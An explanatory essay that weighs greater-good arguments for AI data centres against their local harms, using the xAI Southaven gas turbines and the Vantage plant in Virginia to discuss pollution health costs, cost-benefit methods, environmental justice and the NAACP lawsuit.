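# Can the Greater Good Justify Local Environmental Harm from AI Infrastructure?

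## AI infrastructure, its local harms, and what it means to add up benefits

An AI data centre is a building, or more often now a campus of buildings, full of the specialised chips on which companies train and run models. Half or more of its electricity powers the computing equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, and much of the rest is used to remove the heat. The people who benefit from the models may live anywhere, but the exhaust, noise and water demand affect the neighbourhoods around the data centre and its power supply, and the areas downwind. Defenders of this arrangement often appeal to the greater good, meaning roughly that AI does so much for so many people that some local damage is justified. Assessing that defence takes some environmental science and a good deal of moral philosophy, because the defence assumes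 there is a way to weigh one person's gains against another's losses.

Most older data centres drew one or two megawatts or less, while new requests for grid connections generally exceed 100 megawatts and can approach 1,000, the output of a large nuclear reactor (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026, *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*). Wiseman (2026) cites a Pew Research Center estimate that, as of April 2026, more than 3,000 data centres were operating in the United States and more than 1,500 were in development.

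### What a data centre does to a place

Most of these effects occur together at Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre where Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI trains its chatbot Grok. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that the grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's timetable, so the company ran portable gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By July 2026 state regulators had counted 69 turbines, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 megawatts.

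A gas turbine burns fuel hot enough that nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides. One of these, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the airways of people nearby. Over some hours in the atmosphere, nitrogen oxides also help form ozone, and some turn into nitrate particles. These are part of PM2.5, airborne particles under 2.5 micrometres across, which raise the risk of death even at low concentrations. The gas and the particles reach different people. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, measured the Southaven fleet's plume by satellite and found that the added nitrogen dioxide fell by half within about 4 kilometres. In their air-quality model, half of the deaths from nitrate particles occur more than about 150 kilometres away. So "local" harm has to include harm to people far downwind.

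A turbine's nitrogen oxide emissions depend heavily on whether it has selective catalytic reduction. This equipment mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst, which turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. In Qiang and colleagues' inventory, the Southaven units without it emitted about 0.46 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, compared with about 0.04 for the units with it. Earthjustice's *60-Day Notice of Intent to Sue*, a claimant's document written when the fleet had 27 turbines, also lists fine particles and formaldehyde, a carcinogen, among the pollutants.

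Most data centres take their power from the grid and keep diesel generators for outages. According to emission factors compiled by Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, burning diesel without emission controls releases about thirty times as much nitrogen oxide per unit of fuel energy as burning natural gas in a small boiler. But backup generators run only during tests and emergencies, so neighbours' exposure depends as much on how many hours the generators run as on the type of engine.

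Even a data centre that burned no fuel on site would cause pollution elsewhere, because grid operators meet rising demand by turning up whichever plants have spare capacity. In the United States, these are mostly gas plants and sometimes coal plants. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid therefore prefer marginal emission factors, which measure the change in emissions from a little extra demand, to grid-wide averages. EESI's *Data Centers Are Hotbeds of Health Risks* adds that utilities are building new gas and coal plants, or keeping old ones open, to serve data centres. So a data centre can expose families near an ageing coal plant in another county to more pollution.

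The local burden of a data centre's water use depends more on the size of the host utility than on the size of the data centre. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70 to 90% of the water a data centre withdraws for evaporative cooling never returns, against 5 to 15% for households. Demand also peaks on the hottest days, when other users need more water too. Nationally the volumes are small, around 1% of public withdrawals by 2030. The paper measures local burden by dividing a facility's peak-day evaporation by the most water its host utility can deliver in a day. Across ten US sites, the result ranges from 0.2% in Henderson, Nevada, to 134% for a Meta campus in Lebanon, Indiana, where the city is building new supply. Northern Virginia has the densest cluster of data centres in the world but comes to only about 2%, because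 its utilities are so large. Several of the inputs are default values, so the spread between sites is more reliable than any single figure. A town can avoid the problem by requiring dry cooling, but evaporative systems need 25 to 35% less power for cooling at the summer peak, so saving the town's water can mean more air pollution for people living near a power plant.

Noise comes mostly from cooling fans and chillers, which run continuously, and from generators and turbines. Gaffney compares the sound inside homes near the Southaven plant to a plane that takes off and never leaves, and residents told CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights* (2026) that they had migraines and ringing ears. Measurements are limited. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid give a range of 40 to 59 decibels for communities near operating data centres; the US Environmental Protection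 Agency expects outdoor annoyance at 55. WBHM (2026), a public radio station in Alabama, reports readings in the 70s, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner, from a neighbour who is suing for compensation. Readings taken by a litigant are weak evidence of the typical level, and *Noise & Infrasound*, the city of Linn Valley's guide for residents, calls claims of a constant 96 decibels misleading. But the usual decibel scale discounts low frequencies, and many neighbours complain of a low hum, so a modest reading does not prove that they are exaggerating.

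Data centers also take up land. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, covers about 1,200 acres of former farmland, and a contested project in Prince William County, Virginia, would take 2,100. Power lines and power plants, including clean ones, need more. A Texas solar farm in Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's survey occupies about 2,300 acres to produce 300 megawatts.

### Adding up well-being

Utilitarianism is the most systematic version of the appeal to the greater good. It holds that the right act or policy is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting each person's well-being equally. This view combines three claims, and a person could accept any of them while rejecting the others.

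One utilitarian claim is that only consequences count. A utilitarian judges a breach of a permit, or a failure to ask a town's consent, only by its effects, including any lasting fear and distrust.

Utilitarianism also holds that well-being is the only consequence that matters. Philosophers disagree about what well-being is (pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or a list of goods such as health and friendship), and most utilitarians include the well-being of animals. Krystal Polk told the Mississippi Free Press that at the Southaven site "the noise is excruciating and the scenery is gone," and that the wildlife had suffered too. Utilitarians would count the loss of scenery because people miss it and the disturbance of wildlife because of what the animals go through, but they would give the landscape no value in itself.

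The last claim is that different people's well-being should be combined by adding it. If w₁ is the first person's well-being, w₂ the second's, and so on, then one policy is better than another exactly when it makes the total w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ larger. Philosophers call this aggregation. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), credits Jeremy Bentham with the rule "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". The rule is more egalitarian than its reputation suggests, since a landscaper's family in Southaven counts for exactly as much as a family of shareholders. But it gives no special protection to people who bear concentrated losses. A loss of 100 units to one person lowers the total by the same amount as a loss of one unit to each of 100 people.

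Bentham's more famous slogan, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number," muddles this by combining two quantities, total happiness and the number of people who benefit. Suppose a plant makes two people better off by 2 units each and a third worse off by 10. It benefits the greater number but lowers total happiness by 6, so a utilitarian would reject it.

### Adding up money

Governments rarely try to measure well-being directly. Their usual tool is cost-benefit analysis, in which an analyst compares options by the money value of everyone's gains and losses. The analyst first fixes a baseline, such as what would happen if nobody built the plant, and predicts how each option would depart from it. Next comes a price for every difference. For quiet or clean air, which nobody sells, the analyst estimates what people would pay to have it or would accept to give it up. For deaths the analyst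 uses the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay for small reductions in risk. Finally the analyst shrinks future amounts by a discount rate r and adds everything together:

net benefit = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

where Bₜ and Cₜ are everyone's benefits and costs in year t. A positive total passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, which means that the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do.

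The result of a cost-benefit analysis depends heavily on which years and places are counted. Qiang and colleagues calculated whether catalytic controls on new turbines like Southaven's are worth their cost, using the same turbine, exhaust and value placed on a life in three calculations. Over a 30-year service life, with damage in every state included and a discount rate of 7%, the controls prevent harm worth 1.49 to 1.62 times their cost. Over a single year, about the length of Mississippi's typical authorisation for one of these turbines, the ratio drops to about 0.18. Over 30 years but counting only damage in Mississippi, it is 0.27 to 0.29.

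Even when a cost-benefit analysis has the right scope, it adds up money, which is an imperfect measure of well-being. A household might be able to spare only $300 a year for quiet, while a software firm would pay $1,000 a year for the computing that makes the noise. Comparing the dollar amounts favors letting the noise continue. But if the noise means a year of broken sleep for the household, and the firm would hardly notice losing $1,000, a utilitarian would stop the noise. Some objections to cost-benefit analysis therefore come from utilitarians.

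People often invoke "the greater good" without having done either sum. After the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued over the Southaven turbines in April 2026, the US Department of Justice asked to join the case on the company's side. According to Gaffney, it argued that shutting off the power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. Those may be weighty considerations, but adding them up would require an estimate of how much innovation or security the country would lose if, say, the company had to fit catalysts first.

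Macdonald's (2026) student essay, *Do the environmental costs of AI data centers justify construction moratoria?*, comes closer to weighing the benefits against the harms. Macdonald assumes that AI's large benefits will arrive and asks how much environmental harm would justify giving them up, observing that most people accept felling a small wood for a hospital but reject mass deforestation for slightly cheaper meat. Macdonald concludes that data centres take too small a share of the world's energy and water to justify halting construction. That may be a fair reply to a worldwide ban, but not to a town whose water system cannot meet a data centre's peak demand, because the town depends on its local supply.

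### What "justify" could mean

Suppose that running one facility in a particular way produces total gains that exceed the total losses, compared with the next best option. Is it permissible to impose those losses on one community? AI as a whole may do immense good, but this calculation should count only the marginal benefit, which is what the world gains from running these turbines now without catalysts, rather than running them with catalysts or waiting for the grid.

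People who answer yes tend to say that the gains "justify" the harm, and they may mean any of four things:

- The outcome is better. There is more good, all told, with the facility than without it.
- The act is permissible. The company does no wrong in building, and the state does no wrong in letting it.
- The victims have no complaint. Nobody who breathes the exhaust can reasonably object to how others have treated them.
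- Nobody owes the victims anything, whether money, a clean-up or an apology.

An act can produce a better outcome and still be wrong, and a permissible act can still leave someone with grounds for complaint or a claim to compensation. A surgeon who killed one healthy patient and used the organs to save five might bring about a better outcome, but almost everyone thinks the act would be wrong. A city may be permitted to build a sewage works it badly needs, but the district that already has the last three can still complain that officials picked it again. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a stranger's empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong, and the owner would be hard-hearted to complain, but the hiker still owes the owner for the furniture.

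For a utilitarian, an act is right if it has the best outcome of the available options, so the first two claims are either both true or both false once every option is considered. The claim about debts still does not follow, because paying the victims is a further act whose consequences a utilitarian has to assess separately.

### Environmental harm in AI ethics

Academic AI ethics was late to consider environmental harm. In *Towards an Environmental Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, van Uffelen, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) find that the field has concentrated on transparency, privacy, safety, responsibility and bias, while most writing on AI's environmental footprint measures the damage without asking when it is permissible. They do not think the damage alone makes AI wrong, and point out that cars also pollute but few people conclude that all driving is wrong.

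Some philosophers who did consider the environment were suspicious from the start of adding up benefits and harms. Davis (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Sustainable?*, summarises the position of Aimee van Wynsberghe and Henrik Skaug Sætra, who want to assess AI as part of an economic and political system rather than as an isolated machine. For instance, comparing the energy AI uses with the energy it saves is misleading if firms use every saving to produce more. A careful analyst could include that effect, so it is a stronger objection to narrow tallies than to adding up in general. Davis's other worry, that AI concentrates power in a few companies, is harder to quantify.

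Van Uffelen and colleagues accept adding up benefits and harms but deny that this is enough. "Equity is not the same as adding and subtracting advantages and disadvantages," they write. It also matters who bears the burdens. They borrow the environmental justice movement's distinction between fair distribution, fair procedure and recognition, which here means treating people as full partners in social life. They suggest that developing an AI system meets the standard of fair distribution only if the system's benefits outweigh its environmental impact, it does the most it can for the worst off, and it pushes nobody below a minimum level of well-being. Fair procedure requires giving everyone affected a voice, with extra weight for the groups hit hardest.

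All the conditions must be met, so a system that helped millions but drove one neighbourhood below the minimum would be unjust however large the total benefit. As worded, the conditions are also very demanding, since hardly any commercial product does the most it can for the worst off. The authors offer them as a starting point and admit that they are vague. They also admit that a hobbyist's pleasure in ChatGPT and damage to an ecosystem may be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit of measurement. This leaves no method for checking whether the benefits outweigh the impact, as the authors require.

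## How much harm data centres do, and who bears it

For air pollution, at least, researchers can measure the harm that AI's benefits would have to outweigh. Epidemiologists and economists have spent decades estimating how many people a given amount of exhaust will kill and how to value those deaths in money, and several teams have recently applied this work to data centres.

### From exhaust to dollars

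The Vantage data centre in Sterling, Virginia, in the suburbs of Washington, runs on eight gas turbines of its own while it waits for a grid connection, with dozens of diesel generators in reserve. Cork and Dominici (2026) estimated its health costs in *Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility*. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, commissioned the study.

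They had no record of the plant's actual emissions, so they started with the most its permit allows in a year, including 56.5 tons of PM2.5 and 95 tons of nitrogen oxides. This overstates the pollution if the plant runs below its limits. But the permit sets no limit on ammonia, so they left it out, even though it can escape from catalytic controls and helps form particles.

A dispersion model then estimates how far the wind carries the pollutants, how they react on the way, and how much they raise concentrations downwind. The most detailed models can take weeks to run on a high-performance computer, so most studies of data centres use simplified ones. COBRA, a free program from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives results by county. InMAP, which Cork and Dominici used for their maps, can show differences between neighbourhoods. Both produce annual averages, so they don't show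 short periods of very high pollution.

Total exposure depends on how much the concentration rises and how many people breathe the air. In Sterling, the annual average would rise by 0.137 micrograms per cubic metre, against a federal limit of 9. Across neighbouring Fairfax County, it would rise by only 0.026. But because Fairfax has 1.1 million residents, it would receive 38% of the total exposure, more than twice the share of Loudoun County, where the plant is.

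Next comes a concentration-response function, which converts exposure into expected deaths:

deaths per year = P × m × (1 − e^(−βΔC))

Here P is the number of people, m is their ordinary death rate, ΔC is the rise in PM2.5, and β measures how strongly deaths respond to it. Epidemiologists estimate β by following large groups of people for years. COBRA uses two values, about 0.0064 and 0.0113 per microgram, so it gives its results as a range. For small rises in PM2.5, doubling the rise roughly doubles the extra deaths. Cork and Dominici estimate that an extra 0.1 micrograms causes about 0.7 deaths a year per 100,000 people, slightly fewer than die in house fires. In Sterling, with 31,000 residents, that works out at roughly one extra death every three years, though no one could identify which death the pollution caused. Similar functions are used to estimate asthma attacks, hospital admissions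 and missed school days. COBRA covers particles and ozone but not formaldehyde or the direct effect of nitrogen dioxide on the lungs.

The value of a statistical life converts the deaths into dollars, but it is not a price on any particular person's life. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* gives an example in which people will pay an average of $10 each to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together, 100,000 of them will pay $1 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million. Economists estimate the real figure from surveys, purchases of safety equipment and the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs.

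The United States has no single official value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, while the EPA has recommended $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis. Each agency normally applies one value to everybody, so a poor person's death counts as much as a rich person's, even though poorer people can afford to spend less on safety. The method leaves out most of the harm a death does to family and friends. It also doesn't account for how the risk came about. A roofer gets higher pay for taking a dangerous job, but nobody in Sterling made a similar agreement with Vantage.

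For Vantage, the whole calculation gives 3.4 to 6.5 deaths and $53–99 million in health damage a year. The deaths account for all but about $4 million of that damage.

### Estimates for the whole country

In *Health-Informed Computing*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran COBRA for all the data centres in the contiguous United States. In each of 14 grid regions, they assigned data centres a share of power plant pollution equal to their share of electricity use. They then added pollution from backup generators, assuming these emit 10% of what their permits allow. For 2023 they estimate 433 deaths and $6.67 billion in health costs, more than 90% of it from power plants. For 2028 they project health costs of $11.7 billion if demand grows slowly, or $20.9 billion and about 1,260 deaths if it grows fast.

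The 2023 health cost equals 44% of what the data centres spent on electricity. It is only 1.31% of the national health costs of burning fuel in power plants, factories and buildings, and Han and colleagues call the national burden modest. They stress that COBRA is a screening model, which cannot establish the effects of a particular site, and that its emissions data reflect regulations only up to May 2018. Spread evenly, the 2023 cost would be $47 per household. In the worst-affected county it is roughly $330 per household, about seven times that average and about 200 times the cost in the least-affected county.

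*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates that about 2,800 data centres operating in 2025 cause $24.6 billion of damage a year. Of that, $20 billion is climate damage, which falls on the whole world and mostly in the future, and $4.59 billion is damage from local air pollution. Muller uses the location and power rating of each data centre and, assuming that they run at 55% of capacity, estimates that they use about 250 terawatt-hours a year, or 5 to 6% of US electricity. Muller then estimates the pollution from average emission rates for each grid region, uses a model called AP4 to estimate the resulting deaths, and values the climate damage from each ton of carbon dioxide at about $190. The total falls to $9.9 billion if that damage is valued at $50 a ton, and rises to $33.6 billion if the data centres run at 75% of capacity.

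Han and colleagues' estimate of health costs works out to about $38 per megawatt-hour, and Muller's to about $18. Much of the gap seems to come from the last steps of the calculation, where Muller counts only deaths, values each at about $10 million compared with roughly $14 million in COBRA, and assumes a milder response to PM2.5. Assuming a steeper response adds about $6 billion to Muller's total, all of it health damage, which would put Muller's health costs above Han and colleagues'.

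Both papers also use average emission rates rather than the marginal rates that Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid prefer. Averages are a reasonable way to divide up existing pollution, but they are less useful for deciding whether to build another data centre.

Muller uses an International Energy Agency estimate that AI accounts for 15% of data centres' energy use. That would make AI's share of the damage $3.7 billion, or about $0.7 billion counting only damage to health. Because AI is growing so quickly, 15% is probably too low by now. Many of the other uses of data centres are harder to defend, such as cryptocurrency mining, which causes a quarter of the damage in Muller's estimates.

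Muller finds that the national damage of $24.6 billion equals about 5% of what the data-processing and hosting industry added to gross domestic product (GDP) in 2024. The ratio varies widely by state. Data centres in North Dakota cause damage worth more than five times the industry's output there. California produces 37% of the industry's output and causes 2% of the damage, while Virginia produces less than 3% of the output and causes nearly 18% of the damage. Muller assigns the damage to the state where a data centre stands, although much of the harm occurs elsewhere.

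Muller calculates that if AI raises US GDP by 0.5%, the damage from AI alone is 2.4% of the gain. This is probably the best numerical support for the greater-good defence. Even if AI caused four times as much damage as Muller assumes, the gain would still be about ten times the damage. But the calculation compares AI's total benefit with its total pollution, so it does not measure the extra benefit of running a data centre in a dirtier way.

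Han and colleagues tested a scheduling program that moved computing between a large technology company's 13 US data-centre locations based on health costs, electricity prices and a charge of $50 per ton of carbon. Estimated health costs fell by 25%, and electricity costs and carbon emissions fell slightly. The test let each site use up to one and a half times its normal energy, which may not be possible for a company short of chips. Still, if the result is roughly right, about a quarter of the harm to health could be avoided without reducing the amount of computing.

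### Estimates for single sites

Both national studies treat data centres as ordinary grid customers, so they don't capture the situation in Southaven, where xAI generates its own power from gas. The Southern Environmental Law Center, whose lawyers represent the NAACP in its suit over the turbines, commissioned Cork's consulting firm, EmPower Analytics Group, to study the site. The center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) puts the health damage at $30–44 million a year. That figure covers the 41 permanent turbines xAI was then proposing, but not the 27 temporary turbines it was already running without an air permit. Mississippi later approved the permanent plant, and in April the center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI's personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026) announced a challenge to the permit.

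The Southaven total is about half the Vantage total because far fewer people live downwind of the plant, but the people most exposed at Southaven would be much worse off. PM2.5 in some communities there would rise by 0.5 micrograms, more than three times the rise in Sterling. The law center compares the added risk of death to the average American's risk of dying because of a drunk driver. Which plant an official ranks as more harmful therefore depends on whether the measure is total damage or harm to the worst-affected person.

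In April 2026 the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality disputed Cork's figures in its reply to the Vantage study. Its *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (2026) reports that in 2025 the plant emitted 69% of the PM2.5 and 47% of the nitrogen oxides that its permit allows. It also reports that when staff compared InMAP with the EPA's preferred model for another project, InMAP gave concentrations at least five times higher. From these findings, the department concludes that the study overstates the health damage at least tenfold.

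The point about emissions is fair. Damage scales with emissions, so the estimate should probably come down by a third to a half. The case for the fivefold correction is much weaker. Staff could compare the models at only one location, and Cork and Dominici took their dollar figures from COBRA, which has its own dispersion model. The department suspects that COBRA's model is even less accurate, but an inaccurate model could make the estimate too low as well as too high.

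The department also points out that PM2.5 at monitors in the region fell by about a quarter between 2023 and 2024, the year the turbines started, but it acknowledges that smoke from Canadian wildfires had raised the 2023 readings. A rise of 0.1 micrograms would be hard to detect among swings that large.

The deeper disagreement is over whether air that meets the federal standard can still harm health. Northern Virginia meets the PM2.5 standard, and the department argues that harm below it is speculative, though it concedes that it has no expertise in health-impact calculations. Cork responds in the Piedmont Environmental Council's *Clouds of Data and Pollution*: "Being below the federal standard isn't the same as zero health impact." The Piedmont Environmental Council (2026) complains that the regulator addressed compliance when the study was about health. That complaint seems right, but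 it doesn't make the emissions figures more reliable. *Emails Show Virginia Regulators Downplayed Data Center Health Concerns* (Wittenberg, 2026) describes internal emails in which officials hurried to find fault with the study, but these don't make the figures more reliable either.

Vantage says it will shut the turbines down once it has a grid connection, so the study's 30-year total of up to $2.97 billion is unlikely. In a later study for the same council, *Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Remington Tech Park Facility*, Cork and Dominici (2026) avoid some of these problems by including ammonia and assuming that about nine of the 13 proposed turbines run at a time. They estimate $25–42 million a year, or $12–21 million if the plant emits half of what its application requests.

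Air quality measurements around xAI's first Memphis data centre are hard to interpret. Researchers who analysed satellite data for TIME found that average nitrogen dioxide in South Memphis rose by 3% after the site opened, while peak levels right around it rose by 79%. AM 920 The Answer's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens* reports that researchers found no measurable worsening in the surrounding neighbourhoods. These findings conflict less than they appear to, since peaks can rise sharply while averages barely change. Chunrong Jia of the University of Memphis modelled the turbines and found no threat to local air if the company's claims are true, according to The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality if company's claims are true*. Outsiders often can't check such claims. Cork says in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public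 Health's *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers* that researchers often lack full data on how much such plants run.

### Who bears it

Some of the people worst affected live far from any data centre. Several of the hardest-hit counties in Han and colleagues' estimates are in West Virginia, partly because coal plants there supply data centres in Virginia. Even the diesel generators at Virginia's data centres do much of their damage elsewhere. Three of the five jurisdictions with the highest cost per household from those generators are counties in Maryland. Loudoun County, which has the largest concentration of data centres, ranks tenth, at about $30 per household a year. People in Maryland and West Virginia cannot vote out the officials who approve the data centres, as Loudoun's voters can.

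The harm also tends to fall on places that already have dirty air. Across US counties, Han and colleagues find a correlation of 0.84 between the household cost of pollution from data centres and the household cost of pollution from fuel-burning in general. Some of this correlation is built into their method, which assigns data centres a share of existing power plants' emissions. But the effect is real wherever demand from data centres keeps an old coal plant running.

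Evidence on race and income comes from individual sites, and it is mixed. Oil & Gas Watch's *Wave of gas plants for data centers threatens communities* describes the neighbourhoods around the company's turbines on the Tennessee–Mississippi line as lower-income and majority Black. Cork's analysis of the planned Southaven plant found that the people most affected would have lower incomes and high rates of asthma. Near Vantage the pattern is different, as Cork and Dominici's census figures show:

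| | Areas where PM2.5 rises by more than 0.01 micrograms | Areas where it rises by more than 0.1 | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 2,495,800 | 54,700 | 8,624,500 |
| Hispanic | 15.3% | 39.8% | 10.0% |
| Asian | 16.3% | 15.7% | 6.9% |
| Black | 13.7% | 7.0% | 18.9% |
| In poverty | 7.0% | 6.5% | 10.2% |
| Median household income | $154,200 | $136,000 | $100,600 |

The people most exposed are four times as likely as other Virginians to be Hispanic. They are richer than the average Virginian but poorer than most people in the wider area the plant affects. The common claim that data centres pollute poor communities fits Southaven much better than Sterling.

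Critics often call places like South Memphis "sacrifice zones". In the 1970s, Americans arguing over strip mining in the West spoke of "national sacrifice areas", meaning land that mining would ruin for good. Environmental justice campaigners later applied the idea to inhabited places, usually poor or non-white ones, where officials keep allowing heavy pollution because the products are useful to people elsewhere. People who use the term are accusing those in charge of repeatedly letting the same people lose out, and of finding this acceptable because those people have little power. The term isn't tied to any particular level of PM2.5. One plant in a prosperous suburb probably doesn't make it a sacrifice zone, but 41 turbines in a neighbourhood that already has several polluters might.

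Adding up expected deaths gives such places less protection than one might hope. If deaths rise in a straight line with pollution, an extra microgram does the same damage in a dirty neighbourhood as in a clean one of the same size and health. Resources for the Future mentions studies that find a steeper response at low concentrations and a flatter one at very high levels. If those findings are right, a planner who cared only about total deaths would have some reason to put new pollution where the air is already worst. But the formula also multiplies by the ordinary death rate, so the same exposure produces more expected deaths in a community whose health is already poor, which is a reason not to put pollution there.

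### Leaving the harm out

On 12 January 2026 the EPA issued a rule on emissions from new combustion turbines, which data centres increasingly install for their own use. In the accompanying analysis, the agency said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing PM2.5 and ozone. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) quotes the agency's explanation that earlier analyses had given the public "false precision and confidence". The EPA will still count tons of pollution, and it says it may return to dollar values once it trusts the modelling. It still puts a dollar figure on what the rules cost companies.

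The complaint about precision has some merit. Two careful national estimates differ by a factor of two per megawatt-hour, and Cork's and the Virginia regulator's estimates for a single plant differ by a factor of ten. Resources for the Future, an economics research institute, replies that the EPA has published ranges and sensitivity tests alongside its central estimates for decades, and that panels of outside scientists have repeatedly endorsed the agency's methods. It adds that compliance costs are uncertain too. The turbine analysis has six lines on that uncertainty, including a note that its costs may be too high, but still reports those costs in dollars.

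The EPA also questioned whether cutting PM2.5 below the federal standard does any measurable good. Resources for the Future answers that the standard is a policy judgement about where the evidence is strongest, and that the EPA cited continuing evidence of deaths with no safe threshold in its 2024 rule. When it announced that rule, the agency estimated up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent.

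Concern about false precision justifies publishing a wider range of estimates, but not leaving the estimate out, because a sum that omits a harm in effect values it at zero. *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* reports that a 2024 analysis valued the benefits of tighter turbine limits at $27–92 million a year. Even the low end of that range is well above zero. Omitting the harm could also reverse a decision, because the catalytic controls that Qiang and colleagues found worth their cost over 30 years would then appear to have costs but no benefits.

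Cork's studies have similar gaps. They count only illness and death from particles and ozone, so the $30–44 million figure for Southaven doesn't include harm from noise.

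## The argument from the greater good, premise by premise

On 25 July 2025 xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX, told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it planned to generate power in Southaven. Four days later the regulator sent a two-paragraph reply saying the gas turbines would need no air permit. It called them "mobile" because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would leave within twelve months. By November, 18 of them were powering Colossus 2, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

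The NAACP sued in April 2026 under a provision that lets private citizens enforce the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. Its lawyers argue that turbines weighing 100 tons or more, standing on concrete pads and connected to gas lines, make up a power plant, which needs permits and pollution controls before construction. The NAACP is seeking fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation and an order stopping the turbines until xAI complies.

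The Justice Department brought the greater-good argument into the case on 15 June, when it asked the court to let it join the suit and have it dismissed. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the department wrote that the suit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security". It relied on a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief AI officer, who called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security" and said Grok had helped US forces send munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote in support, and DeSoto County News reports his claim that xAI's $20 billion investment will create thousands of jobs and keep electricity rates from rising for other customers.

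xAI made its own case to a federal appeals court in October. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) quotes the company's warning that, if the turbines stop, Grok "would effectively cease to function", and reports that it expects losses in the billions of dollars. xAI also denies doing much harm. It points out that the area meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and PM2.5, and it calls the turbines "truly temporary", because a state order sets a retirement schedule for each one and nearly a dozen have already gone.

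### What the court has decided

Coleman (2026), in *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem*, explains why the government's request was novel. The Justice Department usually blocks a citizens' suit by arguing that it is already prosecuting the polluter. In this case the department was not prosecuting anyone, and it argued that the executive branch may decide that nobody should prosecute.

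Judge Debra Brown rejected that argument on 19 October 2026. She let the government join the case but held that it had no power to end it. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that Brown also called the national security rationale irrelevant to the motion. The Justice Department had more or less agreed, conceding in its own filing that its policy reasons "do not dictate" whether the court should dismiss. Four days after the ruling, the department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the suit cannot go on over the government's objection. By then it had already appealed, without waiting for Brown's written order. She called the appeal premature, and the appeals court refused to pause the case.

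On 30 October Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss, in which the company argued that it had relied on the regulator's letter. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but found that the letter did not bind the court and that the plant is not a mobile source. In its rule on turbines, issued that January, the EPA had noted that it has historically treated even portable turbines as stationary. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) stresses that the ruling does not settle whether xAI broke the law. In late November Earthjustice's case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, listed nothing newer than that ruling and no decision on the order to stop the turbines.

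Neither ruling weighed the military's need for Grok against the neighbours' air quality. The court will probably have to do so when it decides the pending request for a preliminary injunction, because a judge must consider the balance of harms and the public interest, as well as whether the harm is irreparable, before granting one.

### Where else people make the argument

Investors and executives were making this argument well before Southaven. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and described deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder. A year later Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a conference in Washington that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. Both men spoke only for themselves.

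Since 2025 the argument has been US government policy. A January 2025 executive order, which the Justice Department quotes in its motion, commits the country to AI dominance "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". In *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, the White House promised to reject "radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape" while building data centres and the energy supply to run them.

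In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more careful version of the claim that delay leads to deaths. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will die of something, and a sufficiently capable AI might prevent many of those deaths. Bostrom is writing about when to build such an AI, not how to power it, but a company waiting for a grid connection could use the same argument.

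### Four premises and a gap

Put together, these statements suggest an argument with four premises:

1. AI brings very large benefits.
2. Those benefits depend on this facility.
3. The local harm is smaller than the benefits.
4. It is permissible to do whatever produces the greatest total well-being.

The conclusion is that the company may run the facility as it does now.

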